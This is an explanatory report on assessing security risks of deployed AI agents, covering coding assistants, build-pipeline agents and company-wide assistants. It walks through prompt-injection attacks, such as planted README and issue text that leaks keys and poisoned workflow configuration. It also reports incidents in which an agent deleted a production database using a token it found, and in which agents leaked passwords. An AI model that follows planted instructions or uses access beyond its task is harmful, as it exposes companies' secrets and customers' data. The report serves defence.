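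Staufer and colleagues compiled an index of products, starting with 95 candidates and keeping 30 that were publicly available, widely used or from important developers, and capable of general-purpose work at the end of 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, 13 are enterprise platforms and five are browser agents. The index excludes tools that companies build for themselves and products limited to one field, such as GitHub Copilot, so it would leave out most build-pipeline agents. It shows that browser agents are an established product type, although none of Goel's scenarios is about one. For their detailed case studies, Staufer and colleagues chose one product from each category based on public interest and avoided using the same company twice.

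Logs give a closer view of what agents do, though mostly for programming. *AgentLogs* (2026) collects records of cloud coding agents working in public GitHub repositories. It covers about 50 times as many repositories as the earlier SWE-chat collection, which had 707. An analyst can follow a task in these logs from the request to the outcome, but the logs don't cover private company code. *AgentLogs* contrasts its approach with a Microsoft study of 13.5 million conversations, which published only totals. An outsider could not use those totals to check whether any agent had read a secret and then sent it somewhere.

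### What one provider's data cannot show

In Anthropic's sample, about 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which is about 8,000 actions. These figures are reassuring overall, but averages are a poor guide to the riskiest deployments. For example, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

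Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Claude can also miss human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot see. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests rather than real use.

The most serious limitation for choosing scenarios is that Anthropic cannot reliably link separate calls on its public interface to the same agent. If one call reads a file of customer records and another opens a web page, Anthropic may miss a leak. A provider may also be unable to tell what else the agent's credentials would have permitted, since much of the surrounding system belongs to the customer. Anthropic also drops groups of actions that come from too few customers, which protects privacy but removes the rare deployments that an analyst might want as a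 worst case.

More data from the same source would not solve this. A newer study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Its data make it possible to follow whole sessions, but only in one product. Usage data can suggest which kinds of deployment a company should look for, but the company needs its own records to find out what its own agents could do.

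### A procedure for choosing

The following procedure combines the four grounds:

1. List every deployment, including pilots and agents that employees have set up themselves.
2. Fill in the record for each one.
3. Group the deployments by the features that determine their risk.
4. Choose one from each group.
5. Add the deployment that could do the most harm, if it isn't already there.
6. Check which deployments and combinations of features the chosen cases leave out.
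7. Decide which changes will reopen the choice.

Here are eight invented deployments at one company, each reduced to six features. "Secrets" means credentials that the agent's tools could read, and "several users" means people with different permissions.

| Deployment | Reads untrusted input | Secrets in environment | Runs code | Triggers a more privileged process | Serves several users | Sends outside |
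|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant on a programmer's laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Build agent that tests changes and starts releases | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company-wide assistant for documents and email | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Help agent on the company's website | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Travel agent in a manager's logged-in browser | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
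| Invoice agent that starts payment runs and emails suppliers | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Security agent that reads logs and has accounts locked | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sales-analysis agent on a server that analysts share | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Under a simple grouping rule, one deployment can stand for another if it has every "yes" the other has. The coding assistant can then stand for the travel agent, the build agent for the security agent, and the company-wide assistant for the website agent. The invoice agent and the sales-analysis agent need groups of their own.

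An analyst who used only the coding assistant, the build agent and the company-wide assistant, as Goel does, would cover six of the eight deployments, the most that any three can cover. All six features appear somewhere among the three, but only ten of the 15 possible pairs of features occur together in at least one of them. An analyst who checked one feature at a time would miss this gap.

One combination missing from the scenarios is an agent that can both trigger a more privileged process and send data outside. For example, an instruction planted in a supplier's invoice could make the invoice agent request a report from the payment system, receive every supplier's bank details and email them to the attacker. Neither existing scenario would reveal this leak, because the build agent has only the first capability and the company-wide assistant has only the second.

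The sales-analysis agent has two more missing pairs, because it serves several users on a machine where it also runs code and can read secrets. A user who is allowed to see only French sales could ask for a comparison with Germany. The agent might then write code that uses the database password on the server and return the German figures. This leak requires no planted instruction or outside attacker, so a security analyst who looked only for prompt injection would miss it.

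Covered deployments still need checking, because a representative can reveal a route to harm in another deployment without revealing the right fix for it. For example, a company might make its coding assistant safer by taking away the command line. That would not protect the travel agent, which has no command line but can still read a hostile web page and act through the manager's accounts. The website agent and the company-wide assistant have identical rows, but strangers use the first and employees use the second. If the company thinks this difference matters, it should add it as a seventh feature and group the deployments again.

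The deployment with the greatest potential for harm may have few features. The security agent has only two, but a planted line in a log could lead it to have every employee's account locked at once, including those of the people who would unlock them. The analyst would find this risk in the record's entries for authority and reversibility, not by counting the "yes" answers. The security agent should therefore be the extreme case, even though the build agent already covers its features.

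The company has reduced eight deployments only to six scenarios, but the reduction would be greater with more deployments. Six yes/no features allow 64 patterns. By Sperner's theorem, a result in combinatorics, at most 20 of these can be chosen so that none contains all the "yes" answers of another, so two hundred agents would need at most 20 representatives plus any extreme cases. If the company has time for only three scenarios, it should at least record that they don't cover the invoice and sales-analysis agents.

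The choice should be revisited whenever an answer changes from "no" to "yes". For example, the company might let the website agent issue refunds through the payment system. The agent would then trigger a more privileged process on behalf of several users, a combination that none of the eight had before. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend reassessing an agent after new integrations, a different deployment model or a change in the data it can access.

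A deployment can change without anyone reconfiguring the agent centrally. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users who had completed about 750 sessions. A company that recorded "the programmer approves each command" when it installed the assistant should check a few months later whether that is still true. It can also watch for new public tools. Stein notes that an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built one into their own products.

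## What are the risks of a coding assistant with a command line?

Goel's first scenario is an assistant that analyses code repositories, searches them for patterns, runs tests and writes documentation. It works through a *shell*, a command line that people and programs can use to start other programs. The assistant runs in a cloud container that can reach the company's internal services and write to a shared filesystem. Its keys are in *environment variables*, named values that a program automatically receives from whatever started it. Here is the ten-field record for this assistant.

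| Field | Goel's coding assistant |
|---|---|
| Task | Analyse a repository, search it, run its tests, write documentation |
| Identity and credentials | API keys and other credentials in environment variables; owner and lifetime unspecified |
| Authority held directly | Any command the container permits, and everything the keys open |
| Authority through other processes | Possibly that of any program that later runs files from the shared filesystem |
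| Environment | A container in the cloud; operator unspecified |
| Inputs by trust | Code and documents that an attacker may have written |
| Destinations | Internal services, the shared filesystem and outside addresses |
| Stored state | Files on the shared filesystem |
| Independent decision points | None described |
| Reversibility | The company can revoke a leaked key, but may be unable to undo what a thief did with it |

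The unspecified details make a large difference. A thief could do much more with a permanent key to the company's cloud account than with a key that opens one test database for ten minutes.

### From a document to a stolen key

In Goel's example, an attacker edits a repository's README, the document that introduces a project, to suggest commands for analysing the code. The assistant runs the commands, which inherit the keys, and outgoing requests carry the keys to the attacker. The theft has six steps, each with its own condition.

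| Step | Condition | Control that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hostile text enters the repository | Outsiders can write to something the assistant reads | Open only repositories with trusted contributors |
| 2. The assistant follows the text | The model treats it as part of the task | Filters or a more resistant model, neither fully reliable |
| 3. The assistant runs a command | The harness permits it without effective approval | No shell, a short list of permitted programs, or careful approval |
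| 4. The command receives the keys | The keys are in the environment | Keep secrets elsewhere |
| 5. The command sends the keys out | The network allows the attacker's address | Block every destination that isn't on a list |
| 6. The attacker uses the keys | The keys still work, and work from outside | Short lifetimes, narrow permissions, quick revocation |

The attacker needs all six conditions, so one reliable control at any step would prevent this theft. The choice of control still matters for other kinds of harm. If the company blocks only outside traffic, the attacker could use the same README to instruct the assistant to delete records on an internal service with its keys. Keeping the keys out of the environment would stop both attacks, unless the internal service accepts requests without a key.

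Google released Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the command line, on 25 June 2025. Two days later the security firm Tracebit reported a flaw that allowed almost exactly this attack. According to SC Media, the test repository contained a harmless code file and a README with the full text of a well-known software licence. Tracebit had hidden instructions in the licence, which few people would read to the end. According to ITPro's *A flaw in Google's new Gemini CLI tool* (2025), Gemini CLI classified the resulting command as an ordinary text search and ran it without asking. After two inputs from the user, the command had sent all the user's environment variables to an outside server, with no sign of this on the screen.

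The attack worked on a real product, but Tracebit built the repository for a hypothetical victim, so the case doesn't show that anyone lost keys to it. Google's fix shows users the commands and asks for explicit approval of anything suspicious, which addresses only the third step. A user who keeps keys in the environment and approves commands without reading them could still lose the keys.

### From suggestions to production access

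Liu and colleagues distinguish four deployment models in their extension of the ARC framework for coding assistants. The last column of this table applies Goel's hostile README to each model.

| Model | What the assistant can do | Expected tier | What the README could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Suggest code | Low | The programmer accepts a harmful suggestion |
| File-level agent | Change files and run read commands, with approval | Medium | The programmer approves a harmful edit |
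| Autonomous multi-step agent | Work for 30 minutes or more, perhaps without approvals | Medium to high | Keys leave before anyone looks |
| Production-connected agent | Reach production, cloud or regulated systems | High | The assistant changes or deletes live data |

Even autocomplete can do harm. Liu and colleagues cite a controlled study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but believed their code was more secure.

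The deployment model helps users check the autonomy level they have chosen and tick the relevant items on a list of 20 risk factors, such as leaked credentials and modes that bypass permission prompts. It does not affect an assistant's ARC tier. Goel's assistant fits the third model, or the fourth if any of its keys gives access to a production system, though a company may not know which of the two applies.

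PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), it hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing. It searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

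This agent's task would probably have placed it in the third model, but the token made it an example of the fourth. There was also no attacker, so a filter for planted instructions would not have helped. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, although the token was in his own company's code. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Such a delay protects customers whether an agent is mistaken or hijacked.

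### Laptop or hosted container

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026) warns that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. On a programmer's laptop, these may include access to login keys for other machines, saved cloud credentials and the source code of every project she has worked on. A malicious command can also add an attacker's code to a file that runs whenever she opens a terminal. That code would then run even after the agent's session ends, and without the agent's restrictions.

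A hosted container usually holds less than a laptop, and the company can destroy it after each task, but moving the assistant there achieves little if someone then copies the programmer's keys into it. Goel's container also has risks that a laptop may not. If the assistant writes a harmful script to the shared filesystem, a colleague's assistant might run it the next day. The programmer is also less likely to be watching. Ordinary containers share the host operating system's kernel, and an attacker could exploit a flaw in it, so NVIDIA recommends a full virtual machine where possible.

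### The parser bug

In an example from OpenAI's guide, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, a program that interprets structured text. The agent is allowed to read the private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, which is a proposed change for colleagues to review. It is not allowed to merge the change into the main code or release it. The repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test.

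OpenAI assumes that the agent might obey, and relies on other controls to limit the harm. Package and repository rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent can propose a fix but does not have permission to merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm does not reach production. OpenAI distinguishes here between an attempted action and a completed impact.

Limits on merging have to be enforced in the repository's own settings. If the agent uses the developer's credential and she can merge changes, an instruction not to merge does not prevent the agent from merging. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* (2026) recommends requiring approval for each pull request, using isolated runs that cannot push changes directly to protected code, and giving each tool connection a separate, narrower credential.

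Preventing the merge protects the production code, but some harms happen earlier. Installing a package can run its code immediately, so the rule against unapproved packages has to apply at installation, before anyone reviews the pull request. A test can also read any keys in its environment and send them out while it runs, before the draft pull request exists. The limits on outgoing traffic in OpenAI's example would contain this attack. Opening the draft may also start a build pipeline with more authority than the agent has.

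### Outgoing traffic, configuration files and secrets

NVIDIA's guidance lists three mandatory controls for coding agents: blocking outgoing connections except to known destinations, blocking writes outside the *workspace* (the current project's folder), and blocking all changes to the agent's configuration files. The operating system should enforce these limits, because a harness can inspect the command it starts but not the programs that the command starts.

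Limiting outgoing traffic to a list of approved sites would have stopped Tracebit's attack, provided that its server wasn't on the list. This works less well when data leaves through a site the assistant needs. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that agents exposed screenshots from more than 300 organisations, including billing records. Coding assistants often need GitHub, so a list of approved sites would probably have let the screenshots through. The company would need a narrower rule, such as one that lets the assistant write only to certain private repositories.

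NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, reports in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (2026) that these limits, when well enforced, slowed the team down and made its attacks less reliable. But the team could often still persuade an agent to reveal credentials in the chat. The post draws on six months of assessments but gives no counts, so it is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they do.

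Configuration files need special protection because some contain *hooks*, commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. By editing one of these files, the assistant could make a single planted instruction permanent. NVIDIA would let users change these files only by hand, and would not let the agent edit them even with the user's approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a hosted platform for scientific computing with a less strict rule. Agents there can edit the user's project files freely but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, where such settings are kept.

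NVIDIA's rule seems better for most coding work. Few tasks require the assistant to change its own settings, so the rule rarely interferes with the work, and it removes a decision that the user could get wrong. Neither approach protects a programmer who downloads a repository that already contains a hostile hook.

When an agent can run commands in an environment, any of those commands can read the secrets stored in its environment variables. Ordinary software can reasonably store secrets there, because this keeps them off the disk, but an agent can leak them even without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that could not find its configuration file during a code review, so it read all the environment variables and leaked working passwords. The account is hard to verify because it comes from a security vendor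 and does not name the company.

NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets in a separate secrets manager and issuing short-lived credentials with narrow permissions when a task needs them. This is safer, but a planted instruction could still lead the assistant to request a credential and misuse it, so the credential's permissions matter as much as where the company keeps it.

### What the user approves and what runs

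Most coding tools also rely on the user to approve risky actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how 15 systems handle approval and finds that most request it for one command or call at a time. NVIDIA warns that this can lead to approval fatigue, and AWS advises companies to reserve human review for decisions that need judgment.

Even a user who reads a command carefully may approve something other than what runs. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes that a compromised agent must not be able to produce an approval, and that an approval must cover exactly the action that follows. European payment rules already work this way. A payer's confirmation code applies only to the amount and recipient she has seen, so nobody can use it for a different payment.

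A command's effects are harder to predict than a payment's because commands read other files. If a programmer permanently approves the command that runs her project's tests, the assistant can edit one of the tests, and the same command will run whatever the assistant has written. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) finds that standing approvals in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex match the text of a command but don't check the contents of any file.

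Hossen measured how often this gap could matter in 20 public repositories. In each, he took a file that someone might approve, such as a deployment workflow, and identified the other files it would read when run. Of the 542 commits (saved changes) that altered any of these files, 296 (55%) left the approved file untouched, so a check on that file alone would have missed them. One repository accounted for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 44%. These were ordinary changes by developers, not attacks. Most of the approved files controlled automated workflows, so the share for test commands on a laptop could be quite different.

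Hossen's remedy is to tie each approval to every file the run is configured to read. Users would have to renew a standing approval after about one commit in ten, which seems tolerable for a command that deploys software. Knowing which files to include is harder. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce the approval records, and 59 of 62 covered every relevant file. But two of the other three, for a deployment with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files, included none of the Terraform files, and nothing in those two records looked wrong. Hossen recommends taking the list from a source the checker can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of its inputs.

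*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tries judging a command by its effects. A second language model receives the command, the user's task and a report of what the command did when it ran, including any access to credentials. The system keeps the results only if this model approves. This could catch a harmful test whose text looks routine. But a message can't be recalled once sent, so the trial run must happen without real secrets or open network access. The reviewing model may also be wrong, and it is instructed not to treat the absence of an observed effect as proof of safety.

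Standing approvals can also cause leaks. When a programmer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the exact command, including any password, in a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 of these files in public GitHub repositories. They exposed 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, about 2% of the repositories that contained such a file. Claude Code tries to keep the file out of shared code, but this protection doesn't carry over when the project is copied to another machine. Anthropic's team says it is looking into ways to prevent this.

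### Is the shell essential?

Goel calls shell access essential to the assistant's work, but NVIDIA advises companies to avoid command-line tools wherever possible. Both are partly right. Searching code and writing documentation require only tools that read and write files, so a company that wants the assistant just for those jobs can do without the shell.

Running tests is different, because a test is a program. If a company replaced the shell with a tool that only runs tests, an assistant that can edit a test could still make it do almost anything the shell could. NVIDIA makes the same point about lists of permitted commands, since common commands for testing code or installing packages can execute whatever an attacker has supplied. Such a list still reduces accidents and makes some attacks harder.

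A coding assistant needs to execute code, but it rarely needs production keys, open internet access or a filesystem shared with other people. Those are the parts of Goel's scenario that turn a bad command into a serious loss. Goel accepts most of this, describing the shell as justified but the authority around it as too often unconstrained. The assistant could run its tests in a disposable virtual machine containing one repository, a database of invented records and a connection to an approved package store. A hostile README could then ruin a test run or produce a bad proposal, but there would be no keys to steal.

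Some tests need a real service, such as a payment provider's system. The company using the assistant can often run these with a test account that moves no money. If a test needs the live system, a person can start it separately, with a credential that expires when the test finishes. This is slower, and may be a nuisance for a team that releases software many times a day.

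## What changes when an agent can start a build pipeline?

A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that turn a change in source code into running software. Suppose a museum sells tickets on its website, and a programmer raises the price of a child's ticket from £5 to £6. Saving the change to the repository is the *trigger* that starts the pipeline. In the first job, a *runner*, usually a temporary machine, copies the code, tests it and packages it as an *artefact*, the file to be installed. The second job, the *release*, uses a deployment key to install the artefact on the live server. The key is one of the pipeline's *secrets*, the credentials that the pipeline service stores for its jobs. If the museum adds an *approval gate*, the release waits until a named person approves it.

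Many projects run their pipelines on GitHub Actions, a service from the code-hosting site GitHub. Each pipeline is a *workflow*, a file in the repository that lists the triggers, the jobs and their commands. Every run gets a temporary token that gives access to the repository.

In Goel's second scenario, a development agent reads a repository and its history, starts workflows, and reads the logs and artefacts they produce. The agent runs in a sandbox, but the workflows have production credentials and can change the company's infrastructure. Goel calls this *privilege amplification*, because the agent can act through a process that has more authority than it does. In his example, the agent follows malicious comments in a proposed change and starts a workflow that deploys to production without proper approval.

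The sandbox would still contain most of the damage from a bad shell command. But it wouldn't restrict the release, which happens on a runner outside the sandbox, with credentials the agent may never see.

### Calculating effective authority

Suppose the museum gives a coding agent a token that can only write to the website's repository. The agent's container can't connect to anything else. The workflow runs on every change, contains the deployment key and has no approval gate.

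The agent's *effective authority* is its own authority plus that of every process it can trigger or alter, followed until nothing new is added. If D is the authority it holds directly, then:

E₀ = D

Eₙ₊₁ = Eₙ ∪ R(Eₙ)

R(Eₙ) is the authority of every process that someone with authority Eₙ could trigger or alter. The calculation stops when a round adds no new authority, which must happen eventually because the museum has a finite number of processes.

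| Round | What the agent can trigger or alter | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | Permission to write to the repository |
| 1 | The workflow, which runs scripts from the repository | The deployment key and the runner's internet access |
| 2 | The live website, whose server holds a database password and a key for the card-payment provider | Customers' details and the power to issue refunds |
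| 3 | Nothing new | Nothing |

An agent whose token only lets it write to one repository can therefore refund every ticket the museum has sold. The token grants no more authority than a coding task needs, since the agent has to save its work somewhere. In Goel's formula, the excess authority appears only if P includes what the agent can reach through other processes.

Tallam uses the same term for the intersection of permissions, which is what a system ought to allow, whereas the calculation above finds what could happen. If an intern who isn't allowed to release software starts the museum's agent, the intersection excludes the release. The agent can still cause one, because the workflow only checks that a change has arrived.

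The calculation gives an upper limit. If the agent could start the workflow but not edit any file the workflow reads, it could only reinstall the current website. An agent that can trigger a process can do whatever the process does with the inputs the agent controls, but if it can change the process, it may be able to do everything the process's credentials permit. Logs can also extend the agent's access. If a failed job prints a key to a log the agent can read, the next round of the calculation should include everything the key opens.

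Altering a pipeline so that it runs hostile instructions is called *poisoned pipeline execution*. In the indirect form, the attacker edits something the workflow file refers to, such as a build script, without changing the workflow file itself. Hossen demonstrated this on local copies of files from two public repositories. In one, an edit to a file describing cloud resources gave a deployed role permission to write to a storage bucket. In the other, changing a single number in a configuration file reduced the human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file detected neither edit.

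The attacker in Hossen's model needs ordinary write access to the edited file. The museum's agent already has this, so an outsider would only need to plant an instruction that the agent follows. If the approval rules are in the same repository, the agent may also be able to remove the gate that was supposed to stop it.

### Agents that run inside the pipeline

The museum's agent works outside the pipeline and reaches it by changing the code. Other agents run inside a pipeline, where a workflow might start them whenever someone opens an *issue* (a bug report or request) or a pull request. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,265 current workflows with signs of coding agents and inferred that 38% review changes, 34% sort new issues and only 6% implement changes.

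| | Agent that starts a pipeline | Agent that runs inside one |
|---|---|---|
| Typical job | Fix a bug and save the change | Review a pull request or label an issue |
| Who can influence it | Its user, and anyone who wrote the code or documents it reads | On a public project, often anyone with a GitHub account |
| What it holds at the start | Its own token, inside a sandbox | The job's token and any secrets in the job |
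| What it can reach | Whatever the pipeline can do with its changes | The job's resources at once, and perhaps later jobs |

An agent inside the pipeline usually reads input from more strangers and needs fewer steps to reach a secret. An agent that starts the pipeline from outside can still end up with more authority, because release jobs hold the production keys, while a job that labels issues may hold only a repository token. Goel's example combines the two cases, since his agent starts the pipeline but also reads a pull request that a stranger could have written.

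*Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) explains that someone who can't write to a repository can still pass text to a workflow that can, even through the title of an issue. Restricting write access therefore doesn't protect the inside agent in the way a maintainer might expect. For pull requests, the exposure depends on the trigger. GitHub's ordinary pull-request trigger withholds the repository's secrets from changes that come from a *fork*, an outsider's copy of the project. A second trigger, `pull_request_target`, runs the workflow in the context of the original project, where those secrets may be available. Maintainers have a good reason to choose this second trigger if they want an agent to review outsiders' changes automatically.

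Outsiders can also influence the agent through its configuration. Coding agents often load a file of project instructions before they start work, and a pull request can add or change that file. If the workflow copies the proposed code to the runner before the agent starts, the agent may treat the outsider's file as the project's own instructions. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on live GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. Seven of nine models followed the planted file in both configuration-file attacks. Six of the nine resisted every attempt to steer them through the text of an issue or pull request, so a model that resists an outsider's instructions there may still follow the same person's configuration file.

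### Confirmed cases

Aikido, a company that sells security scanners, published the best-known disclosure, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, in December 2025. It describes a workflow in the repository for Google's Gemini CLI that inserted the title and body of each new issue into an agent's prompt. The agent had a tool for editing issues and held a repository token, a key for Google's model and a cloud access token. Hostile text in an issue could therefore make the agent publish credentials in that issue, where anyone could read them. The attacker would not have needed a general command line or a separate server to receive the data.

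Google fixed the flaw within four days. Aikido had tested the attack on a private copy with test credentials, which confirmed that the attack worked but not that anyone had used it. According to CyberScoop, Daelman said this was the first evidence of the problem affecting real software projects on platforms like GitHub. Aikido also says at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, but doesn't name them.

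*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar route in an example workflow that Google published for other projects to copy. Google has since fixed that one too. Wang and colleagues formally reported 85 previously unknown cases to maintainers, who had accepted or fixed 24 when the study appeared. By their account, two of the fixed flaws are listed in the public vulnerability catalogue: CVE-2026-44246 in nnU-Net, which analyses medical images, and CVE-2026-42848 in XTuner, a toolkit for training language models. Another was in OWASP's guide to testing the security of mobile apps.

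OpenAI acknowledged a vulnerability in the repository for its coding agent, Codex. When anyone opened an issue, one job asked Codex to choose labels for it, and a second job applied whatever labels came back. In the simplified version that Wang and colleagues describe, the second job can only label issues, so an attack would likely result in a mislabelled issue. A project could therefore have a confirmed vulnerability without being in much danger.

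Cline, another coding agent, had a more serious incident in February 2026. Instructions planted in an issue led to an unauthorised release through a poisoned cache, which stores files for later runs to reuse. An agent that only sorts issues may therefore be able to alter a file that the release job relies on, so caches should be included when calculating an agent's effective authority.

### How many projects are exposed?

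Wang and colleagues scanned 13,392 workflows that use AI tools, from 10,792 repositories. Their software flagged 519. They reviewed each one and judged 496, in 440 repositories, to be exploitable. That is about 4% of both the workflows and the repositories. They did not attack all of these projects, and some attacks could fail in practice because a secret is missing or the workflow no longer runs.

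Of the 496 cases, 393 use GitHub's AI Inference tool, which is simpler than an agent. It generally sends a prompt to a model and returns text, which a later script uses to change something on GitHub. In the other 103 cases, outside text can reach an agent that could act on it directly. Removing the agent's tools would therefore leave many workflows exposed, because in those workflows a script makes the changes based on the model's text.

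Differences between the tools suggest that default settings matter a lot. Anthropic's ready-made step for running Claude Code appears in 5,212 of the scanned workflows but only 13 of the exploitable cases. AI Inference appears in 795 workflows. According to Daelman, the Claude Code step normally runs only when someone with write permission triggers it, though maintainers can switch this check off. Wang and colleagues found no such check in AI Inference. The tools do different jobs, so the default can't explain the whole gap. But among 881 workflows with a possible attack route, a check built into the tool protected 335, while one added by the workflow's maintainers protected 56. Suppliers can evidently prevent more of these flaws by shipping safe defaults than by publishing advice.

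In the newest count, Ogenrwot and colleagues searched about 197,000 active repositories in October 2026 and found signs of coding agents in the workflows of 6,345, or about 3%. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old. More than a quarter of the 6,345 had since removed their agent workflows.

Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of workflows that start from an issue or comment restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% declare what the token may do. Of the 327 workflows that use the `pull_request_target` trigger, 55% restrict who can start them. They read these settings from the workflow files and did not test whether anyone could exploit them. A workflow that declares no permissions uses its repository's default, which may already be narrow. Their figures help maintainers decide where to look, but Wang and colleagues provide better evidence of actual exposure.

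### What the controls cost

Isbarov and colleagues measured several controls against nine attacks that arrive by pull request, along with five ordinary review tasks.

| Control | Attacks that still succeed | Tasks that still work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the repository token on the runner's disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including agent instructions, from the copied code | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
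| Combine the three controls above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Combine all four controls above | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Prevent the agent from merging changes | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Every project should adopt the first control, a one-line change that prevented no useful work in these tests. The filter for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because all nine came from outsiders. It works by refusing to review outsiders' changes automatically, and on a public project those may be the changes that most need automatic review. The table gives only a rough idea of how much useful work each control would prevent, because the tests included just five ordinary tasks.

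A *read-only token* would keep the museum's agent from changing the repository. If the agent had no other way to start the workflow, the calculation of effective authority would stop at round 0. But the agent could then only propose fixes, and a programmer or a separate job would have to submit each one.

A read-only token for an agent inside a pipeline protects only the repository. The job may still hold a key for the model provider, as the Gemini CLI job did. An attacker can also corrupt the agent's review without changing the repository. In one of Isbarov and colleagues' attacks, a pull request contained a weakness in a security check and an instruction file telling the reviewer to ignore code of that kind. Claude reported the weakness when the file was absent but missed it when the file was present. Preventing the agent from merging did not help, because a person who trusted the review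 could still merge the change.

Separate jobs can keep untrusted text away from powerful credentials. One job reads the issue and returns an answer, and another holds the write token and acts on that answer. OpenAI's labelling workflow was already split this way, but Wang and colleagues counted it as vulnerable because outside text could influence the labels that the second job applied. They recommend checking the answer against a fixed list. If the list contains only "bug", "question" and "feature request", the worst a hostile issue can do through that channel is make the second job apply the wrong one of those labels.

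This makes the agent less flexible, because a script can check a label much better than it can check a free-form summary or a code fix. The first job also needs paid access to the model, so an attacker could still run up the bill.

Wang and colleagues also suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This is tidier, but the same text still reaches the model. Daelman reports that Aikido could almost always leak a privileged token from a Claude Code workflow that anyone could trigger, even if Claude had fetched the text itself. The restrictions on the command and the credentials probably matter much more than how the text reaches the model.

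*Protected branches* suit an agent outside the pipeline better. A branch is a separate line of work in a repository, and a protected branch accepts changes only if they meet certain conditions, such as review by another person. The museum could let the agent write to its own branch, protect the main one, and make the deployment key available only to jobs that run from main. The agent could then start tests but not a release. But every change would have to wait for a reviewer, even adding a pound to the price of a child's ticket.

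The museum depends on GitHub to apply these rules correctly. Hossen notes that in December 2025 GitHub fixed a flaw that had made one deployment restriction check the wrong branch. The required reviewer must also be independent, so it can't be another agent that reads the same pull request.

*Human approval* is effective only if the agent can't impersonate the approver. If the museum's agent uses the programmer's account, and she is allowed to approve releases, it may be able to approve its own work. Giving the agent a separate account solves this only if its effective authority doesn't include an approver's credentials. The approval should also cover one exact version of the repository. According to Hossen, some workflows fetch the latest version of a branch after the reviewer has approved it, so they also run anything added in the meantime.

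Goel rates human approval as the most secure option for sensitive operations but the worst for autonomy. A team that releases 20 times a day, with each approval taking ten minutes, would spend over three hours a day on approvals.

The drawbacks of requiring human approval depend on which actions need it. Isbarov and colleagues treat approval before every run as a different kind of deployment, because it ends fully automatic review. Such approval makes little sense for an agent that sorts issues, since a person who reads an issue carefully enough to approve the run could usually have labelled it herself. The museum would do better to let that agent choose from a fixed list of labels without approval, because a wrong label is easy to correct. It would do better to require approval for releases, which can expose customers' details before anyone notices a mistake.

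## What are the risks of an assistant that serves a whole organisation?

Goel's third scenario is an assistant that helps developers across a company. It uses *enterprise credentials*, which belong to the company rather than to any one employee and give access to its private source code and internal services. An employee who cannot open a repository can learn what it contains without planting an instruction or stealing a key, because the assistant can use its own access to answer her questions.

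A stolen account is the more serious case. A thief with a junior developer's password can ask the assistant for material that the developer could never have opened, even when the assistant works exactly as its designers intended. This resembles the way an agent can become an insider threat, on Goel's reading of the reported ROME incident.

### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from the 1970s at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write files in the directory where it kept usage statistics. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no right to change the file, but the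 compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

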